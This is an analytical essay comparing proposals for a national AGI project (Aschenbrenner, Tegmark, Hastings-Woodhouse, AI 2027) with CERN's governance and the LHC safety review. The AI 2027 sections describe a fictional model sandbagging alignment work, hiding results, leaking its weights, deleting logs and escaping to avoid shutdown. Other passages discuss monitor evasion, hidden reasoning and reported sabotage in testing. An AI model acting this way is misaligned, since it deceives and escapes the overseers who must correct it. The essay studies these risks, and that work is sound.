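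The same belief leads him to dismiss a safety treaty with China as "fanciful", because any government worried enough to sign one would also understand that a lag of a few months might be permanent. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage, he argues, whereas under the arms control of the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He would therefore offer China a deal only after it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety rules.

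America also has to keep its lead, and Aschenbrenner doubts that it will. By 2024 China could already make chips good enough for AI, and over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. America's advantage lay in algorithms, which he thinks might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he also thinks someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call. Fences and guards would do little to prevent such a leak, as the Soviet spies at Los Alamos showed.

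### How he would align superintelligence

Aschenbrenner describes alignment, which he used to work on, in more detail than the Project. In *Superalignment*, he calls it unsolved but solvable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's ratings, fails once the raters cannot judge the output. His example is a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater could not tell whether the code contains a hidden security flaw.

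Later systems will also learn by trial and error over long tasks. A model trained to run a business and make money might learn to lie or commit fraud because those strategies work. Aschenbrenner wants alignment to provide a reliable way to add basic constraints, such as obeying the law and answering questions honestly.

His plan has two stages. In the first, people align systems that are only somewhat more capable than themselves, using several methods at once:

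- AI assistants point out suspicious passages, since it is easier to confirm that one line has a bug than to find it among a million.
- Researchers study whether a model that learns honesty on questions people can check stays honest on questions they cannot. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI tested an analogy by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found that this closed some of the gap between them, but not all of it.
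- Researchers look inside the model for signals that it is lying, and read the reasoning it writes out before it answers.
- Testers deliberately plant bad behaviour in a model to see whether safety training removes it. In early work, some of it survived.

In the second stage, these somewhat superhuman systems do the alignment research for their successors. Aschenbrenner sees no chance that people will directly solve alignment for true superintelligence. He expects millions of automated researchers to do it, in the same months that others are making the systems more capable.

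He recognizes that this is circular, because developers who did not know whether the automated researchers were aligned could not be sure they were being honest about alignment. Capabilities research may also be easier to automate, because its results are easier to measure. Joe Carlsmith considers automating alignment research an especially important use of AI labour, and in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he tries to clarify the different ways it could fail.

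Aschenbrenner would therefore add other defences in case alignment failed. The project would run its models on a cluster disconnected from outside networks and might use as much computing power to monitor them as to run them. It would try to remove biology and chemistry from the training data and put off the riskiest training methods as long as it could. He expects a true superintelligence to get round almost any of these measures, and in a footnote calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though possibly the only one available.

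Aschenbrenner's proposal describes the alignment work up to the point where AI takes it over, and mostly assumes alignment after that. He doesn't say what evidence would justify the handover, because the science of measuring alignment is, he says, in its infancy. None of the technical work needs a government, though in 2024 he thought no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

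### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, whose research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked on AI safety since 2017, argued against this strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He mainly criticized the "entente" proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, uses it to achieve military superiority, and offers other countries the benefits in exchange for support. He counts Aschenbrenner among those promoting the same strategy.

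Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it. He challenges those who disagree to publish a plan for controlling it. He argues that any company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because it would rather lose the race to a competitor whose AGI is under control than see machines take over, and so would have reason to share the plan.

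He proposes developing only "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Companies would have to demonstrate control quantitatively, as makers of jet engines must now show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and then press other countries to follow. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties would not apply at first, because neither country would be relying on a promise from the other. It would apply if either government came to believe that uncontrolled AGI would give its rival a decisive advantage.

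Tegmark's readers raised some good objections. Noosphere89 argued that the main question is whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, and sketched an alignment plan in which developers train models on large artificial datasets of human values before the models are capable enough to deceive anyone. Tegmark answered that the plan set no quantitative limit on the risk, and that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. Another reader pointed to published plans and doubted that a country restricted to tool AI could compete. A third complained that defining tool AI as controllable AI turned the proposal into advice to build AI safely. A fourth asked what America should do if China raced regardless, and saw no options except racing too or hoping that China changed its mind.

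In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic repeats the argument that democracies must lead, because otherwise authoritarian governments would shape the rules and use the best models for repression. That is a reason to care who wins, but it does not answer Tegmark's objection that winning is worthless if nobody can control the resulting AI.

Aschenbrenner has a better answer than Anthropic because he wants to stop and check before finishing. But his plan works only if a lead of about two years is long enough. Tegmark thinks waiting another couple of decades would be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make a decade of progress in a year. If he is right and those researchers can be trusted, two years might be plenty. If they can't be trusted, a national project would reach the same dangerous point as the companies would have, somewhat later and with better security.

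### A project that might decide not to finish

Aschenbrenner admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the Project would be organised or who would check its leaders. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse addresses these questions in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She starts from the assumption that the US government has already centralised AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should.

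She sets out three priorities, though she promises four. The first is to keep judging how hard alignment is. It would seem easier than feared if methods for reducing deception kept working as models grew, and harder if deception kept coming back. The second is to keep open the option of abandoning the race. She agrees that stopping dictatorships from dominating the world with AI should be a key aim, but notes that building AGI fast may not achieve it. The third is to plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how the country would use a decisive advantage without violence or provoking an attack. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

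She sees the Defense Production Act as the legal route to centralisation. It lets the executive make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and lets the President control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power. If the government claimed most of the supply for its own project, no one else could train a leading model, even if the companies remained private and no law banned them from trying.

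Hastings-Woodhouse says that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Giving a defence order priority is quite different from buying so much of an industry's output that it cannot carry on its main business. The companies would have strong reason to sue, and a long case could use up the lead that the project was supposed to protect. She also suggests a more modest use of the Act, making Nvidia prioritise a contract for hardware that could verify a treaty.

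The route matters for safety because her most important safeguard, a board that can say no, needs an act of Congress. A President who succeeded in centralising development under the existing Act could gain the monopoly without having to create the board.

### Who may halt what, and when

An engineer watching a training run may be the first to see that something is wrong, and it may be too late by the time a report has gone up through management. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let people at the bottom of the project, as well as those at the top, call a halt.

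| Who | What they may halt | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of the technical staff, however junior | A training run | At once, if they suspect extreme and imminent danger | They justify it to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour, and a credible threat goes to the Board and a senior official within several more |
| The President | Any training run in the project | At once, for example in a diplomatic crisis | The order goes through the same designated person who carries out staff requests |
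| The Board | Development or deployment of a model | At set checkpoints, and whenever a pause reaches it | Work resumes only if a supermajority agrees |

One designated staff member would carry out all these orders. Senior people would take turns in the post, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President would also have to act through this person, because the datacentre would have no connection to outside networks and so no remote switch.

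If anyone can stop the work, a spy or someone who dislikes the project could abuse that power. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a pause and reviewers would have to answer quickly, but she thinks this might be too slow if a model could escape within hours. She prefers letting anyone stop work immediately, with senior approval required for any pause longer than an hour. Toyota has long allowed anyone on its production lines to stop the line over a safety or quality problem, though stopping a factory does far less harm than losing a lead over China would, if Aschenbrenner is right.

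The Board's checkpoints come before and after a model's main training, before staff use the model inside the project, and before it gets access to any new system, data or computing power. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe). If the team couldn't make that case, the project would stop there. Separately, the project would define dangerous capabilities in advance. If a model showed one, the project would halt development or deployment until staff had put effective protections in place.

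Her checkpoints would thus require someone to persuade the Board to continue, whereas in the Manhattan Project someone would have had to persuade the government to stop. A single project could also apply one threshold to all American development, but she warns that fear of losing to China could still tempt its leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive.

She models the Board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons plants. The President appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but need not accept, whereas hers would have binding authority over training at a new scale of computing power and over internal uses of a model. Her Board would decide only technical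 safety questions, leaving strategy and diplomacy to others, although she concedes that the line is not always clear. Civilians would lead it, and most of its irreversible decisions would need a supermajority.

Qualified Board members may be hard to find. Experts on nuclear safety have recognisable credentials, but one survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from government testing bodies and independent safety organisations. She does not discuss whether the President could dismiss members who voted to stop. Without protection against dismissal, the Board might lose its authority after its first unpopular decision.

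### Information, audit, diplomacy and automated research

To give the Board and the President the information they need to act, Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a set list. Urgent warnings would follow the example of CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system that, in its first year, cut the time alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for halting over it, to leave some margin.

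For less urgent disagreements, she borrows a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. She would also broaden the whistleblower protection law, which now covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk.

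An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether its safety methods worked. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A 1983 report by the National Research Council advised agencies to keep assessing a risk distinct from deciding what to do about it, but not necessarily to give the two jobs to different people. The proposal would use different people, because those who must decide whether to overtake China may be inclined to find a risk acceptable. The estimates are the weak point, because forecasters disagree enormously about AI catastrophes and there is no established method for predicting them.

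A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and prepare for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Manhattan Project scientists who later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them rush. A more recent case is the panic in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later analysis suggested that people could have predicted R1's performance from existing trends. The division would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would write plans for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of the weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project.

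Her plan for an American pause is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the United States would offer China a deal from a position of victory. In her plan, the United States would seek a deal after discovering that victory was unsafe. It would tell China that it had stopped, ideally show evidence of the danger, and start negotiating a treaty against building such systems.

That would need a way to check that China had stopped too, so her sixth feature is a project to develop verification technology, probably in one of the Energy Department's laboratories. Inspectors could not tell from physical traces in a datacentre whether its chips had been doing permitted work. One idea is to build controls into the chips that block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted effort, and a RAND study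 that expects such mechanisms to take several years to develop and deploy, so a government would have to start well before it needed them. Since the work reveals little about how to build AGI, she thinks rivals could share it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions.

The last feature applies to the stage that Aschenbrenner leaves to AI. Before automated researchers arrived, the project would decide how much authority they could have and which safety questions they would work on, and the Board would approve the plan. The project would also set a hard limit on how much they could speed up the work. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on review or else check less of the work. A limit would protect human oversight, but it would give up much of the speed that Aschenbrenner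 counts on to solve alignment in time.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would have to delay AGI until the science improved, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's. She would give each proposed alignment method its own team, since it is not clear which will work, but she offers no solution of her own. The safety in her design comes mainly from the project's ability to stop. A government that set up such a project to beat China would have to accept rules that might prevent it from finishing.

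The Manhattan Project had none of these features in full.

| Feature | Did the Manhattan Project have it? | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Partly | Teller's question about the atmosphere reached senior physicists, but secrecy kept Oak Ridge's staff ignorant of a serious hazard, and dissenters had no protected channel |
| Pause protocols | No | The President could have ended the project, but nobody had set thresholds or checkpoints |
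| Board with binding authority | No | The Interim Committee of 1945 only gave advice, and its panel of four physicists were not full members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Partly | Engineers and physicists checked particular dangers from inside the project, with no separate body to check them |
| Geopolitics division | Partly | Investigators found out by late 1944 how little Germany had done, but nobody had the job of reconsidering the project as a result |
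| Verification project | No | Joint American and Soviet tests of verification came decades later |
| Plan for automated research | Not applicable | People did the research |

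## AI 2027: the companies are merged and alignment is worked out step by step

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves open how a national project would solve alignment. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes one possible solution in some detail. In October 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model is secretly working against it. Government officials join the company's management, the President merges its competitors into it, and by April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that seems to do what its overseers want.

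Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not recommend the slowdown ending. They first wrote the race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the same branching point and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control. In a note to *AI 2027*, they call this "overall more difficult", because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad start. They say the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and disagree with many of the choices in it, though they think OpenBrain is right to slow down. They recommend the treaty in *AI 2040* instead, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. But they also write that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, which is a good reason to check whether it could work.

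### The vote to slow down

OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, makes the company's AI research about 70 times faster. It does much of its thinking in "neuralese", strings of numbers that pass from one step of its reasoning to the next without becoming words. Neither people nor Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, can read it. The secret part of the company has about ten experienced alignment researchers.

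OpenBrain's researchers have two clues that something is wrong. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been putting some of its thinking into doing those tasks badly. Probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. But probes give false alarms, and OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

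Then someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee that includes several officials and the company's leaders. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

At this point the other American companies are still competing with OpenBrain. A leak, public anger and a handful of officials bring about the slowdown, and centralisation comes only afterwards. One changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie over whether to slow down. The committee has none of the agreed thresholds for stopping that Hastings-Woodhouse wants, so its members argue over ambiguous evidence while a rival catches up.

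Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and pick out the lies, which researchers use to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold.

The enlarged team takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Every copy claims the work is too complicated for people to understand. But when the researchers press for details, the copies contradict each other. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden its results so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4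 down.

The researchers' progress is partly luck, because the model they caught had already made the discovery they needed, and people could understand it once they knew it was there.

### Buying back the lead

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which speeds up research only 20 times. OpenBrain has spent October training a worse model than it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but according to the notes to *AI 2027*, the American computing power OpenBrain doesn't get is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

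The companies' leaders accept token payments instead of going to court, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged company. Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that if the chief executives resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

The Oversight Committee grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the models, so none can secretly use a superintelligent adviser against the rest. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power.

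By December OpenBrain has lost its two-month lead. But it now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and it slowly pulls ahead again. By February 2028 OpenBrain's model speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150, while American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40%.

Aschenbrenner's project would use part of a long lead to work on safety, whereas OpenBrain uses up all of a short lead and then regains it with its competitors' chips. Regaining the lead is the merger's main contribution to safety in the scenario, and it is possible only because the United States controls most of the world's AI chips. If China had as many, OpenBrain might have permanently lost the race by slowing down.

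OpenBrain doesn't slow down again once it is ahead. In February its new model, Safer-3, lays out three strategies for the President: hold back, race, or make a deal with China. Safer-3 thinks there is still some risk of losing control of its successors, and that it could reduce this risk if it had room to be cautious. The President chooses to race. In April some of the alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. It does so despite having no American competitors, half the world's AI computing power and a committee that has voted to slow down before.

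Merging the American companies also does nothing to make the Chinese model safe. DeepCent's leaders suspect that their model is misaligned, but they choose a quick fix that seems convincing to everyone in the room, and it fails. The good ending therefore depends on OpenBrain's superintelligence being both aligned and stronger than DeepCent's misaligned one. The two eventually divide up the resources of space.

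### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

OpenBrain makes Safer-1 by returning to the base of an older model, Agent-2, and removing the neuralese, so that the new model has to reason in a written chain of thought in English. Developers don't train the model to make its thoughts look good, because a model punished for writing "I will cheat" might learn to cheat without writing it down.

They take two more precautions. They run the model's reasoning through a paraphraser, a program that rewrites it in different words to remove any code hidden in the original wording. They also have separate copies of Safer-1 make, explain and carry out the plans for large tasks.

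Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same as Agent-4's. But its overseers can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting, so they can use it. They can also study how it is misaligned, which they need to know to build Safer-2.

The researchers vary the training, read the resulting model's reasoning to see which principles of the Spec it has adopted, and try again. They would learn much less from behaviour alone, since an honest model and one that only wants to seem honest may act identically. They go through many misaligned models this way. One suggested change is to use perhaps 40% of the computing budget for alignment training instead of 1%. By January they have Safer-2, an aligned model with readable reasoning that is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

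AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking in this process. Hundreds of human researchers read and debate the experiment reports and safety cases. *AI 2027* estimates that people would need many years to do the work alone.

Safer-3 then goes back to a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can't read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can. From then on, each model oversees its successor.

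| Model | Date | Effect on research speed | Who can check its reasoning | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | People | Agent-4 helps to train it without sabotaging it, and a readable model is capable enough to be useful |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 | People | The written reasoning reveals the model's real goals, and one of the training methods produces the right ones |
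| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Safer-2 | Safer-2 understands a much more capable model and reports on it honestly |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligent, with no single figure | Earlier AI systems | No mistake has passed down the chain, although AI systems wrote most of the safety case and the tests |

Aschenbrenner left open what would justify trusting the first AI system that aligns its successors. In AI 2027 that system is Safer-2, and the justification is that people watched its reasoning while they changed its training. This improves on Aschenbrenner's plan, and it also makes the alignment of every later system depend on Safer-2.

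The way researchers build Safer-2 has a weakness, though. They never reward a model for having good thoughts, but they do drop training methods whose models have bad ones. If they tried enough methods, they might eventually choose one that had taught its model to leave bad thoughts out of its written reasoning. This pressure is much weaker than punishing the thoughts directly, because people would be choosing among perhaps dozens of methods. But it still favors models that hide bad thoughts, and the researchers would have trouble telling whether they had chosen one.

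### Whether Agent-4 would accept being shut down

Before the leak, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it expects OpenBrain to let it design the next model and an escape might give it away. Individual copies are constantly switched off in ordinary research and don't mind, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. Once OpenBrain has caught it, Agent-4 has little reason left to put off an escape, and it has been running the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain also has it help train Safer-1, because research is by then too fast for people to manage unaided.

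*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures, drops the assumption that Agent-4 is shut down quietly. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and forms an alliance with the leading Chinese model. It also deletes the most incriminating evidence from its logs, which makes the official tests ambiguous. The President orders OpenBrain to shut it down anyway. By early November, Agent-4 has copied itself from China to datacentres around the world, posted its weights online and offered its help to the leaders of several dozen countries.

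The American government still merges the companies in this version. The President uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival, Elaris Labs, whose model looks more trustworthy, and sets up an Oversight Committee there. These measures don't affect the copies of Agent-4 in other countries. AI Futures also made alignment slightly easier in this scenario and the government somewhat more competent, so incompetence doesn't explain Agent-4's escape.

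Both stories show that the timing of a merger matters a great deal, though neither is evidence about what a real model would do. If a government waits for clear proof that a model is dangerous, it may take over the datacentres after the model has escaped. Strong security for the model's weights would help, provided the model doesn't control that security.

### Whether a readable model can keep up

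Safer-1 is much slower at research than Agent-4, and Safer-2 has to make up the difference in about three months while still reasoning in English. In the later scenario, Elaris Labs at first keeps its model readable to protect its reputation for reliability, but within months the loss of efficiency becomes "impossible to ignore", and it switches to neuralese.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and the first to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra still writes out a chain of thought that OpenAI monitors, so a model can become extremely capable while doing much of its reasoning in text.

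But Astra also does some of its reasoning outside the text. An ordinary model passes its input through its layers once for each word or piece of a word it writes. Astra partly uses recurrent depth, or looping, which sends the input through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

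A little looping isn't necessarily alarming, since every model does some computation between words, and running 32 layers twice takes roughly as much computation as running 64 layers once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible. The worry is that a developer who has started looping could add more loops to save money, until most of the reasoning happens between words. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Companies have a second motive for hiding reasoning, since rivals can train their own models on it.

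A merger would help with this, because a single national developer could accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning and forbid anyone else to do without it. Foreign competitors would still matter. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up human-readable reasoning after only two models, with DeepCent close behind.

### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

Reading a model's reasoning does catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found one of its models cheating on training tasks partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had few ways to reconstruct what had happened other than reading the agents' reasoning, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn. However, Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that a 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki and several colleagues described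 this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

By March 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well a model can control what appears in its own reasoning. A model that does this badly would struggle to keep a plot out of its written thoughts. *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle to Control Their Own Reasoning* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report published by gentic.news, says that GPT-5.4 Thinking did badly and that OpenAI found this encouraging. The result soon became less reassuring, as Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for its successor, Astra.

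OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

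This is a problem for Safer-1. OpenBrain's paraphraser guards against hidden codes, but Astra's written reasoning mostly fails by leaving things out, and rewording can't restore a thought the model never wrote. OpenBrain would have to rely on complicated plots taking too many steps for a model to work through without writing some of them down. That may still be true of Astra, but Safer-1 would be a far more capable researcher and could probably do more without writing.

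The results look less bad for ordinary use, since OpenAI got most of them by instructing Astra to evade the monitors. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be right, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that wrote less reasoning would also have received fewer flags. On 9 September OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, citing the limits of monitoring and signs that the model knows when it is being tested.

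Pachocki told his critics that monitoring might well get harder for reasons unrelated to looping. If so, a national project could ban neuralese and every similar design, as OpenBrain does for Safer-1, and still learn less from reading each new model's reasoning.

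## CERN: what the laboratory is and what "CERN for AI" has come to mean

The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's Project and the merged company in *AI 2027* all answer mainly to the US government, and none could make a foreign rival's AI safe. People who would rather have several governments develop AI together usually name CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, as their model. The laboratory's largest machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring in which beams of protons collide.

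### The treaty

After the Second World War many European physicists left for America, and no European country could afford the machines that physics now required. Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied governments for a shared laboratory, as the AI policy researcher Elliot Jones recounts in a Chatham House collection on governing AI. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the early documents, beginning with the physicist Louis de Broglie's message to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. UNESCO passed a resolution in 1950, governments agreed on a provisional council in 1952, and the founding treaty came into force in September 1954.

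CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The laboratory should also avoid duplicating research in its members' own laboratories, which implies that those laboratories continue their research. Members agree to exchange scientific information, but a member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

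Each member state has one vote on the Council, however much it pays. Only routine business is decided by simple majority, although Jones describes the Council as working that way. Approving the budget takes two-thirds of the states voting. Approving a major new machine, or appointing or dismissing the director-general, takes two-thirds of all member states. Admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.

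CERN's member states share its costs in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, and the Council resets the shares every three years. The Council can cap what one state pays towards a programme and reduce the contributions of poorer members. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. States that join late pay something towards machines already built. The annual budget has been well over a billion Swiss francs in recent years. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of that and has one of the 25 votes.

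The arrangement has lasted more than 70 years, although members can leave with less than two years' notice. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, but Spain rejoined in 1983. Slovenia's official gazette published the country's ratification of the same treaty in 2025 (Uradni list, 2025).

### Whether the collider could destroy the Earth

Some people feared that the LHC might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the machine from starting, as Physics World reported. A federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

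CERN's management had commissioned a safety review from an outside panel in 2003, and it commissioned another as the machine neared completion. The main argument of Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, is that nature has already run the experiment many times:

1. In the LHC, two protons of 7 trillion electronvolts each meet head on. A cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) that hits a stationary proton spends most of its energy pushing the debris forward, so it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to cause an equally violent collision.
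2. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least that much energy hit the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²².
3. Physicists expected each of the LHC's two main detectors to see about 10¹⁷ collisions over the planned life of the experiments. Cosmic rays have therefore already carried out about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through about a billion such programmes. The stars in the visible universe have been through about 10³¹ between them.
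5. The Earth, the Sun and the stars still exist, so collisions like these do not make anything that destroys them.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the last step. Particles created by a cosmic ray fly off at nearly the speed of light, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave new particles moving slowly. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth, while one made at CERN might stay.

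Under general relativity, the LHC could not make black holes, because each collision has only about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other. It could make them only if space has extra dimensions. Even then, they should evaporate almost at once through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted and most physicists accept, though nobody has observed it directly. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, and billions of them would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun with no visible effect.

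That leaves black holes that are both stable and neutral, which would require further departures from known physics. If the world has seven or more dimensions, they would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. If it has five or six, they would grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have produced them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. CERN's public summary cites the survival of these stars as evidence that such black holes are not a danger.

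Physicists had worked out a similar argument about strangelets before Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, opened its collider, RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* notes that heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon's bare surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Ellis and colleagues add that RHIC's measurements fit a simple model in which the LHC would make strangelets, if they exist at all, even less often than RHIC.

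According to *CERN safety report* (2008), a post on a physics blog, five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee fully endorsed the safety review's conclusions. The check still took place largely inside CERN, because four of the five people who wrote the review worked in its theory division and the five who endorsed it sat on a committee that answers to its Council. The treaty provides for that committee and one on finance, but for no body charged with refusing permission for dangerous experiments.

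CERN published its full safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider before switching it on, so anyone could look for mistakes in it. Outsiders could not do the same with Konopinski and Teller's report on igniting the atmosphere, because it was secret.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took up the question of what such a calculation can prove. A physicist who calculates a tiny chance of disaster has calculated the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which it isn't:

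P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

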